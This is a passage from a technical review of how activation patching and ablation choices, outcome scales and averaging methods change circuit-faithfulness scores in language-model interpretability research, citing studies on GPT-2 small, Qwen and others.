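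To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones, on average over the task. They find this constant by gradient descent. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on their measure, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and its average damage is at least that of the best constant in the mixture.

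For the median attention head or MLP in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, the optimized constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 17.7% as much as activity from random prompts and 33.0% as much as the mean. Li and Janson attribute all of the extra damage from these three replacements to spoofing. The optimized constant did 88.9% as much damage as activity from matched ABC prompts, and its ranking of the components was closest to theirs (a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.590 for zeros).

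These results are strong evidence that replacing a component's output with zeros or with values from random prompts exaggerates how much the model depends on the component's information. The optimized constant has the opposite bias, because the optimization selects the value that makes the component look least important. That value may supply something useful for the whole task, such as a constant signal to expect a name. The remaining damage shows how much the model needs prompt-specific information from the component when everything else about its output is ideal. This is a useful lower bound, but it doesn't measure the share of the behavior that flows through the component when the model runs normally.

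### The 87% under other ablations

In 2024, Miller and colleagues tested how much the published 87% depended on such choices. They listed six: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or connections, what to replace the activity with, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

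Wang and colleagues had ablated whole components, used means over ABC prompts, and spared each circuit component only at the token positions where the circuit needs it. Changing these choices moved the score in different directions:

- Ablating connections instead of whole components raised it substantially.
- Resampling from ABC prompts instead of using means lowered it, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole components.
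- Ignoring token positions, so that circuit components stayed intact everywhere and all others were ablated everywhere, lowered it.

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the ablated model favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, and others gave negative scores, meaning that it favors the wrong name. The median was well above 100% when Miller and colleagues ablated connections and distinguished token positions. This result is particularly awkward because that test best matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who had proposed a circuit of specific connections at specific positions.

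Smaller details also affected the score. It rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts used to compute the mean, was higher for sentences that mention the two names in one order than in the other, and depended on whether averaging came before or after dividing.

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". This is convincing for the choice between replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with means, which changes what the circuit has to do. It is less convincing for the choice between ablating components and ablating connections, because a circuit that specifies connections should be tested by ablating connections, which is the stricter test.

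### When a higher score picks the worse circuit

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether switching ablations changes which circuits score higher or only raises or lowers every score. If it only shifts the scores, researchers could use any ablation to choose the best circuit. The paper compares pairs of circuits of the same size on 14 tasks. Four of these use models trained on ordinary text or code, and the other ten use small models built to contain a known mechanism.

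They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 validation prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched those of the full model. They then tested its behavior on 100 new prompts, replacing all activity outside the circuit with activity from other prompts. For most tasks, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For the greater-than task, they measured how often the predicted year came after the starting year. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score does worse on the behavioral test.

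For circuits that four automated methods had found in the models trained on text or code, faithfulness under resampling gave these results:

| Discovery method | Pairs misranked | Average behavioral loss in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The losses are small. Each test prompt was run with three different sources of replacement activity, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a one-point loss is three answers out of 300. Many of these pairs are close to ties, and the choice of test prompts could easily have decided which circuit did better. The two measures also use different outcome scales, since one compares probabilities and the other compares answers.

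Sampling error cannot explain the results for zero ablation. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made alternative circuits by replacing some of a known circuit's connections. On the greater-than task, the misranking rate for these circuits rose from 4.4% when the faithfulness test used resampling to 53.4% when it used zeros, so choosing the higher-scoring circuit under zero ablation was no better than chance. The average loss in misranked pairs rose from 1.2 to 25.5 points.

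Geng and colleagues argue that the cause is context distortion, in which a circuit's components receive unusual inputs during the test and the score partly reflects how well they process those inputs. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that faithfulness had misranked on both the validation and the test prompts. They then restored the full model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. For 96 of the pairs, they found a set of connections whose restoration reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

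This shows that the surrounding activity can determine which circuit ranks higher. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original errors, because the search tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair. It would help to know how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals can also perform part of a circuit's computation in its place.

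The behavioral test is itself an ablation by resampling, so it is not independent of the scores it is used to evaluate. When faithfulness under zeros disagrees with the test, the definition of misranking treats the resampling result as correct. A researcher who had used zeros for the behavioral test might have concluded that resampling misranks circuits. Geng and colleagues also note that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them. Their published reference circuit for completing Python documentation agrees with the full model on only 34% of answers, and several automated methods found circuits that agree more often.

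The models with known mechanisms provide some outside evidence. In one of them, zero ablation ranked an edited circuit above the known mechanism in 71.7% of comparisons, even though those edited circuits gave the model's answer 61 percentage points less often on average. Resampling made this error in 1.1% of comparisons. This favors resampling only somewhat, because the Tracr example shows that a known mechanism can require additional connections under zero ablation. The study establishes that the choice of replacement can change which circuit looks better, but not that its behavioral test identifies the true mechanism.

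### Activity the model never produces

A patch can put the network into a state that no prompt would produce, which researchers call off-distribution. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this when they corrupted prompts with random noise, as Meng and colleagues had done. On normal indirect object sentences, the name movers give an average of 58% of their attention to the correct name. Swapping the names in the prompt preserves this pattern but makes the other name the correct one. Adding noise to the repeated name splits the attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%.

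This difference affects recovery scores. Restoring the clean output of the S-inhibition heads gave a score of 104% when the corrupted prompt had swapped names, but only 49% when it had noise. The noise also seemed to disrupt the name movers, so restoring the signal that normally directs them was not enough. In factual recall, however, the peak that Meng and colleagues had found in the middle MLPs was two to five times higher with noise than with another subject in the prompt. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend changing words rather than adding noise wherever possible.

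A patch combines activity from two prompts, so it can produce an unrealistic state even when both prompts are real. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a layer of two neurons whose natural activity fills a disk of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the disk's edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk, at a distance of √2 from its center.

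An internal state that natural inputs never produce is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but misleading if it activates a route the model does not normally use. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden neurons that assigns an input to class A if any of them is active. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second neuron, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to an input from class B changes the answer to A. For one type of class B input, however, it does so by activating only the third neuron, so the result does not show how the network recognizes natural inputs from class A.

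They also show that a patch can seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another. They therefore advise researchers to report how far the patched activity is from natural activity, and to repeat patches in different contexts. Whether a departure from natural activity matters depends on the claim. In their example, the patch is good evidence that the added vector can control the answer, but poor evidence about the mechanism that produces the answer on ordinary inputs.

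### Directions inside a component

A single component can carry several pieces of information, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction in its activity. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that this method can give a high score to a direction the model does not use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x, and its output is

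0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x.

Only the third unit copies the input to the output. The first unit has an output weight of zero, and the second is zero for every input. Patching activity from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, only along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, so the recovery score is 100%, although neither of the first two units normally contributes to the output.

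The patch works because the first unit differs between the inputs and the second can affect the output. Patching along their combined direction uses the difference in the first unit to change the second. Comparing noising with denoising would not expose the problem, because the network is linear and so the two results agree. Patching the third unit alone would also give 100%.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They searched for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first, and patched it between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They looked in the MLP of layer 8, and in the residual stream after that layer:

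| Patched activity | Fall in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

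These percentages are relative to the clean outcome, so a complete reversal would be 200%. Patching the direction in the MLP appears to remove almost half of the behavior, while patching the entire MLP slightly strengthens it. In the residual stream, patching the direction gives similar results to patching the whole stream, and removing the ignored part of the direction makes little difference. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream because no route bypasses it.

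Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real activity naturally varies in directions that have no effect through later weights, so a direction is not wrong just because part of it has no effect. They also try removing that part from the third unit of the copying network, which is plainly the correct answer because it alone determines the output. Patching what remains moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct unit fails the test.

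That calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than the original. Wu and colleagues expect that rescaling it to full length would increase the test's error, but in this network rescaling moves the output all the way to 5. But it does the same for the misleading direction, so the test still cannot distinguish the two. Their criticism still holds, but for a slightly different reason than the one they give.

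They also regard a direction that reverses only 4.2% of answers as a failed search rather than a convincing false discovery. This is reasonable if the goal is to find a variable that controls the model's answers. Even so, the 46.7% is not a mediated share. Patching the whole MLP has almost no effect of the intended kind, so the model cannot be using that MLP to carry nearly half of the behavior. The percentage correctly describes the effect of the patch, but researchers can't infer from it what the MLP does without the patch.

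### Well-defined interventions

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they ask how many deaths obesity causes. People can lose weight by exercising, having surgery or taking up smoking. These have very different effects on mortality, so "the effect of losing weight" has no single value until someone specifies the method. Many epidemiologists will not interpret a causal estimate unless it corresponds to a well-defined intervention.

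Researchers describe several different patches as "removing the head", including setting the head's output to zero, to a mean, or to its value on another prompt. Each patch is well defined, since anyone with the model and the prompts can repeat it exactly, but that description is ambiguous. There is no reason to expect these patches to have the same effect.

Whether a well-defined intervention is relevant depends on the question it is meant to answer. Zeroing a head is relevant if an engineer plans to delete it. For a claim about how the model distinguishes two prompts, the relevant intervention is to replace the head's activity on one prompt with its activity on the other, even though the resulting combination may be unnatural.

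### One mediator on four scales

Even when researchers agree on a replacement value, the mediator's share depends on how they measure the outcome. Suppose a model chooses between two names, and the corrupted run has a logit difference of −4. The mediator and the bypass each add 2 when they are clean, so either one alone gives −2 and both together give 0. The effects add up in logits, so the mediator's share is 50%.

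The probability of the correct name is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the logit difference. It is 0.018 in the corrupted run, 0.119 when one route is clean, and 0.5 when both are. The mediator raises it by 0.101 when the bypass is corrupted and by 0.381 when the bypass is clean. The total effect is 0.482, so the pure indirect share is 0.101 / 0.482 = 21% and the total indirect share is 0.381 / 0.482 = 79%. The difference of 58 percentage points is mediated interaction, which is zero when the effect is measured in logits.

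Two other common scales, log probability and KL divergence, give different answers again. KL divergence measures how far a probability distribution is from a reference distribution, here the clean run's. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

| Outcome | Corrupted | One route clean | Both clean | Pure indirect | Total indirect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
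| Logit difference | −4 | −2 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.5 | 21% | 79% | 58% |
| Log-probability | −4.02 | −2.13 | −0.69 | 57% | 43% | −14% |
| KL divergence from clean run | 1.33 | 0.43 | 0 | 67% | 33% | −35% |

(The percentages are rounded separately.) The two routes look like an AND gate on the probability scale and somewhat like an OR gate on the last two scales. The sign of an interaction therefore depends on the outcome scale as well as on the model's components.

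The shares also depend on the starting logit difference. If the same two routes raise it from −2 to 2, the pure and total shares are both 50% when measured in probability. If they raise it from 0 to 4, the pure share is 79% and the total share is 21%. Probability changes fastest near 0.5, so the contribution that moves it through the middle of the range accounts for most of the change. Accuracy exaggerates this pattern because an answer counts as correct as soon as the logit difference is positive. If the logit difference starts at −3, both routes are needed to make the answer correct, so they act as an exact AND gate. If it starts at −1, either route is enough, so they act as an exact OR gate.

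Logits are arguably the natural scale for studying mechanisms, because a component can easily add a fixed amount to them. But users see the model's answers, and measuring how often those are right requires probability or accuracy.

Medical researchers encounter the same problem when the outcome is a yes-or-no diagnosis, which they usually analyze in log odds. In one medical dataset with a continuous mediator, the proportion mediated ranges from 9% to 77%, depending on the formula and on which variables are standardized (divided by their standard deviations):

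| Formula | Original units | Outcome standardized | Full standardization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect / (indirect + direct) | 12% | 12% | 47% |
| Indirect / total | 13% | 12% | 77% |
| 1 − direct / total | 9% | 11% | 11% |

With an ordinary linear regression, all three formulas would agree. In a logistic regression, adding the mediator changes the scale of the other coefficients, so the direct and indirect effects no longer add up to the total, which explains the small disagreements. The 47% and 77% come from multiplying the exposure's effect on the mediator, in the mediator's original units (0.67), by a mediator coefficient that is no longer in those units (−0.23 instead of −0.04). An estimate based on natural effects gives 12%. When the mediator in the same dataset is also a yes-or-no variable, the estimates range from 6% to 32%.

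### What each scale hides

The logit difference can change a lot while few or no answers change. Makelov and colleagues' direction in the MLP lowered it by 46.7% but reversed only 4.2% of predictions. In a more extreme example from Wu and colleagues, a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, which halves the logit difference but doesn't change the model's choice. Accuracy, by contrast, changes only when an answer flips, so it can miss a component that contributes most of the evidence for an answer if removing that component doesn't flip the answer.

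Probability can miss harmful components because it cannot fall below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments with swapped names, the corrupted run gave the originally correct name an average probability of 0.03, so denoising a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of about 0.027. Denoising the negative name mover L11H10 lowered the probability by 0.022, so it was missed. With ABC prompts, the starting probability was only 0.0005, and probability missed both negative name movers, while the logit difference detected them.

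The scale can also change where a behavior seems to be located. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in the factual recall task with noise, the total effect at the subject's last token was 1.74 times the total at its middle tokens when measured in probability, but 0.77 times when measured in logit difference.

KL divergence compares whole output distributions, so it can detect changes that a comparison of two names misses, but it does not show their direction. In the two-name example, noising a helpful head might lower the clean logit difference from 0 to −2, and noising a harmful head might raise it from 0 to 2. Both changes give a KL divergence of 0.43, which shows that both heads matter but not that one works against the right answer. Denoising is less affected, because restoring a harmful component can move the corrupted run further from the clean one. Zhang and Nanda detected both negative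 name movers this way.

The size of a KL divergence also depends on how confident the model was before the intervention. Suppose that removing a mediator leaves each of two models with a 50% chance of the right answer, and that one model started at 99% and the other at 70%. The logit difference falls to zero in both models, a 100% loss, but the KL divergence is 0.64 for the first and 0.08 for the second.

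Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) encountered such problems in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, a study of chain-of-thought reasoning, the text a model writes before its final answer. They treated the written reasoning as the mediator and any direct influence of the prompt on the answer as the bypass. They measured how necessary the reasoning was by blocking its influence on the answer and calculating the KL divergence from the original answer distribution. A larger divergence should mean that the model relies more on its written reasoning.

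Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B were compared on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, which it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The KL measure also showed a statistically significant difference between the two models, but in the wrong direction, because blocking the reasoning changed Qwen3-8B's answers less. A second KL measure, which blocked the prompt instead of the reasoning, was unreliable when a model was almost certain of its answers, because it varied with the remaining uncertainty and did not cleanly track how much the model relied on the bypass.

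The reversed result shows that a statistically significant difference in KL divergence is not enough to decide which of two models relies more on its reasoning. It does not prove that the KL measure was wrong about mediation. The comparison covers only two models, and a model could admit that a hint influenced it but still take its answer straight from the prompt, without needing its written reasoning.

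## Averaging recovery over prompts

Researchers usually patch hundreds of prompts and report one percentage for all of them. The way they average can change that percentage several-fold, even with the same mediator, replacement value and outcome scale.

### Five summaries of four prompts

Suppose a researcher denoises a mediator on four prompts:

| Prompt | Total effect | Amount recovered | Recovery score |
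|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000% |

On the fourth prompt, the model behaves almost the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so there is hardly any effect to recover. There are at least five ways to summarize these results:

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 1.75 / 3.025 | 58% |
| Mean of ratios | (50 + 50 + 50 + 1,000) / 4 | 288% |
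| Median ratio | middle of the four scores | 50% |
| Mean clipped score | (50 + 50 + 50 + 100) / 4 | 63% |
| Mean bounded score | (50 + 50 + 50 + 0) / 4 | 38% |

The ratio of means is the share of the total effect, summed over all prompts, that the patch restores. It equals the average of the individual scores weighted by each prompt's total effect. The fourth prompt has less than 1% of the weight but adds about 8 percentage points to the ratio.

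The mean of ratios is the expected score of a prompt chosen at random. Here it represents none of the prompts, because the fourth prompt contributes 250 of its 288 percentage points. The median represents a typical prompt, and it would still be 50% if the fourth prompt's score were −1,000%.

Clipping replaces scores above 100% with 100% and scores below 0% with 0%, so it counts the fourth prompt as a complete success. The bounded score instead measures how closely the patched outcome matches the clean one. It counts the fourth prompt as a complete failure, because the patch overshoots the clean outcome by nine times the total effect.

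### Prompts with opposite signs

A mediator can help on some prompts and hurt on others, and these effects can cancel in an average. Suppose the total effect is 4 on each of two prompts, and denoising the mediator recovers 3 on one and −3 on the other. Recovery is 75% on the first prompt and −75% on the second, so the ratio of means, the mean of ratios and the median are all 0%.

The total effects can also have opposite signs. Suppose they are 4 and −3 on two prompts, and the patch recovers 2 on the first and 0 on the second. The ratio of means is 1/0.5 = 200%, although the patch restores only half of the first effect and none of the second.

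Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* when studying how language models grade text from 1 to 5. Their outcome is the model's expected rating, and by design the clean prompt deserves the higher rating in only half of the pairs. They therefore reverse the signs of the effects for pairs with a negative total effect before adding them up. In the example above, this gives 2/7 = 29%.

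### Extreme scores on single prompts

For the indirect object circuit, Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over prompts and then divided. Miller and colleagues found that dividing for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher percentages. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The formula divides by the full model's logit difference, so scores this large occur when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits. If its logit difference is 0.01 and the ablated model's is 2, the score is 20,000%.

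Even without these outliers, the scores varied widely, with the middle half spanning as much as 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues see this as a defect of the circuit, which matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They warn that very high and very low scores can balance out to a good average, and encourage researchers to examine the worst case too.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They measure unfaithfulness, the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, so 0 is perfect. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, one of their tasks, the outcome is the probability of verbs in the right form minus that of verbs in the wrong form. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.267. As the circuit grew, its unfaithfulness rose to about 80, meaning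 its faithfulness was about 8,100% or −7,900%.

Adding connections should make a circuit more like the full model overall, but it can worsen the match on a single prompt. This can happen when a smaller circuit matches the model on that prompt by coincidence, while computing something quite different on other inputs. To remove such coincidences, Wu and colleagues also calculate a "pessimistic" unfaithfulness, which is the worst value for any circuit of at least the given size.

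The most extreme recovery values usually occurred on prompts with total effects near zero. The absolute gap between the circuit's outcome and the model's tended to be smaller on these prompts than on others, but dividing by the near-zero total effect magnified it.

### Selective contribution scaling

A small total effect need not produce a bad score. If every connection's contribution shrank in proportion to the total effect, a circuit would recover the same share of it on every prompt. Wu and colleagues found that contributions do not all shrink in proportion, a pattern they call selective contribution scaling.

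They score each connection so that the scores add up to the total effect across any set of connections that cuts every route from input to output. When the total effect is larger, a few important connections contribute much more, while the many minor ones contribute only slightly more. The minor connections therefore account for a larger share of the contributions on prompts with a weak effect. A circuit of limited size contains mainly important connections, so it leaves out a larger share of the contributions on those prompts.

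An invented example shows the consequence for a circuit that contains only the important connections, assuming that contributions simply add up:

| Prompt | Important connections | Minor connections | Total effect | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong effect | 3.7 | 0.3 | 4 | 92.5% |
| Weak effect | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Weak effect, routes opposed | 0.2 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 2,000% |

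The circuit misses the clean outcome by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.19, so its largest error is on the prompt with the best-looking score.

The evidence for this explanation is a chain of rank correlations in two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, on three tasks. Most of the correlations have the expected sign, but many are not statistically significant, partly because some circuits already match the model on nearly every prompt. The greater-than task fits the explanation less well because the absolute gap first grows with the total effect and then shrinks. Wu and colleagues left out the strongest effects when they tested that step.

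### Harmless variation and real errors

Wu and colleagues conclude that variation in unfaithfulness between prompts is "largely benign". This is convincing for most of their extreme values, because the absolute gaps on those prompts were small. But a total effect can also be near zero because large contributions cancel, as with the mediator that adds 3 while its bypass subtracts 2.9. A circuit that contains only that mediator scores 3,000% and misses the clean outcome by 2.9. It omits the bypass, which matters, and only the absolute gap distinguishes this case from the harmless ones.

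The argument also leaves unexplained much of the variation that Miller and colleagues found, because a few prompts with tiny denominators cannot spread the middle half of the scores over 50 points. Miller and colleagues tested a single circuit on sentences from 15 templates, whereas Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt or each template. Using separate circuits removes errors from applying a circuit to prompts it does not fit, and those errors may be much of what Miller and colleagues measured.

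For whole datasets, Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of means. Automated methods usually average each connection's score over prompts before choosing a circuit, so the chosen circuit should account for the summed behavior. The ratio of means also prevents prompts with tiny total effects from dominating. However, it allows errors on different prompts to cancel. If the total effect is 4 on each of two prompts, and a circuit recovers 6 on one and 2 on the other, the ratio of means is 100%. That is the correct share of the dataset's total effect, but it doesn't show that the circuit matches the model on either prompt.

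### Bounded scores

Averaging can't help when the goal is to explain the answer to one particular question. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, tried this with multiple-choice questions about marketing and the model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The outcome is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. They give three examples:

| Question | Clean | Corrupted | Circuit | Standard score | Bounded score |
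|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

The three standard scores, computed from unrounded outcomes, have a mean of 63%. That looks like a respectable result, even though every score is either below 0% or above 100%.

For the first question, the total effect is only 0.12, so a moderate overshoot produces a score above 200%. For the second, the total effect is negative because the model does better on the corrupted question than on the clean one. The circuit does worse than the model does on either, yet the standard score is a recovery of 132%. The third score is less of a numerical artifact. The total effect is large, at 0.43, and a very bad score is appropriate because the circuit turns a confident correct answer into a preference for the wrong ones.

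Wu and Barez propose to replace the standard score with normalized deviation faithfulness, the bounded score in the tables:

bounded score = 1 − min(|clean − circuit| / |clean − corrupted|, 1).

The bounded score is 100% if the circuit's outcome equals the clean one, and 0% if the two differ by at least the size of the total effect. A standard score of 50% or 150% gives a bounded score of 50%.

The bounded score doesn't show the direction of an error or how far it exceeds the total effect. The first and third questions both score zero, although one circuit improves on the model's answer and the other makes it much worse. A circuit that leaves the outcome at its corrupted value also scores zero. Small denominators still matter, since an error of 0.1 is enough to reduce the fourth invented prompt's score to zero. The formula only limits how much such a prompt can distort an average.

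### Summaries over circuit sizes

The bounded score comes from a measure in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025), which compares methods for finding circuits. MIB summarizes faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes with two measures. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance is the area between that curve and 100%, so lower is better.

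Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 50% over half of the range of circuit sizes and 150% over the other half. Then the performance ratio is 100% and the distance is 50%. In the performance ratio, overshoot cancels undershoot, and the ratio is higher for circuits that leave out components that work against the right answer. The distance includes both errors but not their direction. Neither measure shows the size at which a method starts to work, or how much its circuits vary between prompts.

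### Rank recovery

Kulumba and colleagues avoid the denominator by counting correct rankings. Their models judge whether two passages have the same author. The clean run uses a passage by the author of a reference text, and the corrupted run uses a passage by someone else. Rank recovery is the share of cases in which the patched model still ranks the same-author passage above the other, so chance is 50%.

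This measure suits their models because some models' scores are so close together that tiny changes produce enormous percentages. But it ignores how far the score moves, and it excludes cases that the unpatched model gets wrong, which for one model made up 44% of the hardest group. Rank recovery was too coarse to follow gradual changes early in training, so Kulumba and colleagues returned to percentage recovery for those curves, despite its extreme values.

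### Pooled scores and vanishing denominators

In their study of grading, Feldhus and colleagues mainly report the median of the individual scores, after dropping pairs whose clean and corrupted ratings differ by less than 0.05. They compare this with a pooled score, the ratio of means with corrected signs. When Gemma-3-12B judged whether one sentence follows from another, restoring five connections gave a pooled score of 110%. The median reached 96% with 25 connections.

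Aggregation only partly explains the 110%. Feldhus and colleagues call it an artifact of aggregation because pairs with large total effects dominate the pooled score. But that score is a weighted average with positive weights, so at least one pair must score 110% or higher, an overshoot that the median doesn't show. The median of individual scores can also exceed 100%, as it did for another model and task, where it was 102%, also with five connections.

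Pooling protects against a few prompts with small total effects, but it doesn't help when the average effect is small. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) encountered a small average effect in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, when they tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions about which object is in a box of a given color. The corrupted and clean outcomes were almost equal over the whole dataset. On these questions, one circuit had a faithfulness of 57%, and another, found on different prompts, had 249%.

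To measure the uncertainty, they drew two random samples with replacement from the 200 test prompts, scored the same circuit on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. They defined the noise floor as the difference between the two scores that only 5% of the repetitions exceeded. For the colored boxes it was about 122 percentage points, so they excluded the comparison. For the other datasets, the noise floor ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 points, with a median of 5.6.

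Rai and colleagues also decided not to clip their scores. Of the 817 values in their tables, 125 are below 0% or above 100%. Clipping would have made it much harder to notice that the colored-box score had failed.

### Confidence intervals over prompts

Researchers usually get an interval from the bootstrap, resampling prompts instead of people and recalculating the whole summary each time, including its denominator. For the four invented prompts, the result depends only on how often the fourth one is drawn:

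| Times drawn | Probability | Ratio of means | Mean of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 42% | 58% | 288% |
| 2 | 21% | 73% | 525% |
| 3 | 5% | 116% | 763% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1,000% | 1,000% |

The 95% interval runs from 50% to 116% for the ratio of means and from 50% to 763% for the mean of ratios. Four prompts are far too few for a trustworthy interval, but the same instability occurs in larger samples if a few prompts account for most of the average. A bootstrap interval can also be misleadingly narrow when the average total effect could be zero, as with the proportion mediated in epidemiology.

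An interval over prompts applies only to the kind of prompts in the sample. A thousand sentences from one template give little evidence about other templates. The interval is also calculated for a fixed circuit, although a researcher who started with different prompts might have found a different one.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

Maxime Méloux, François Portet and Maxime Peyrard reported in 2025 that EAP-IG, a common automated method, finds significantly different circuits when researchers resample prompts from the same source. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. A gradient here is the rate at which the outcome changes with a connection's activity. For each connection, EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activity from the corrupted to the clean input by the average gradient along the way.

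Wu and colleagues attribute part of the instability to this formula, because a connection's activity may change mostly where its gradient is unusually high or low. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activity during that step. To compare the methods, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other more than EAP-IG's did, or about as much. CEAP mainly improves repeatability, since its circuits were not consistently more faithful.

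The Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap, is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Rai and colleagues found an index of 0.58 for circuits from two halves of the same dataset, compared with 0.026 for random circuits. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.58 share about 73% of their connections.

Feldhus and colleagues split each set of prompt pairs in half ten times and compared the 100 highest-scoring connections from each half. The average index varied much more widely, from 0.22 to 0.78 across models and tasks. The lowest value was for Gemma-3-12B on restaurant and business reviews with 145 pairs, and it rose to 0.47 with 500. In the larger Gemma-3-27B, the halves agreed more on components (0.65) than on connections (0.34) on a grammar task. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that large models have several equivalent routes between the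 same components, but noisy estimates could also explain the low overlap.

### Circuits from rephrased prompts

Rewording a prompt can change the circuit almost completely, or only as much as resampling the data does. When Feldhus and colleagues reworded only the grading instruction, the new circuits overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlap with each other. Renaming labels such as "Premise" and "Hypothesis" as well usually lowered the overlap by another 10 to 25 points.

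Wu and colleagues compared templates that differ more. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual prompts formed two groups with almost no connections in common. In one test, they applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to the prompt "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model's preference for the right verb form was 0.120. The preference was 0.072 with that prompt's own circuit and −0.224 with the first prompt's circuit, where the negative value means a preference for the wrong form.

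They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task has countless possible templates. The results show that a circuit from one template may not fit another. The stronger conclusion is less certain, because the templates also change what the experiment compares. In some templates, the noun that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts is the last word. In others it comes earlier, so attention heads have to carry its grammatical number forward. We should expect different circuits in that case, even if the model handles agreement in a unified way.

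Rai and colleagues tested how well circuits transfer between the two variants of a task in each of 136 pairs. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the borrowed circuit fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than the noise floor. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for recalling the contents of the first box in a list had a faithfulness of 93% for that box but 27% for the eighth.

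A high average over mixed prompts can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues combined arithmetic problems with questions about boxes and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The combined circuit had a faithfulness of 92% on arithmetic and 70% on the boxes. But the circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −17% on the boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 12% on arithmetic. Of the combined circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither.

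## What to report and what it supports

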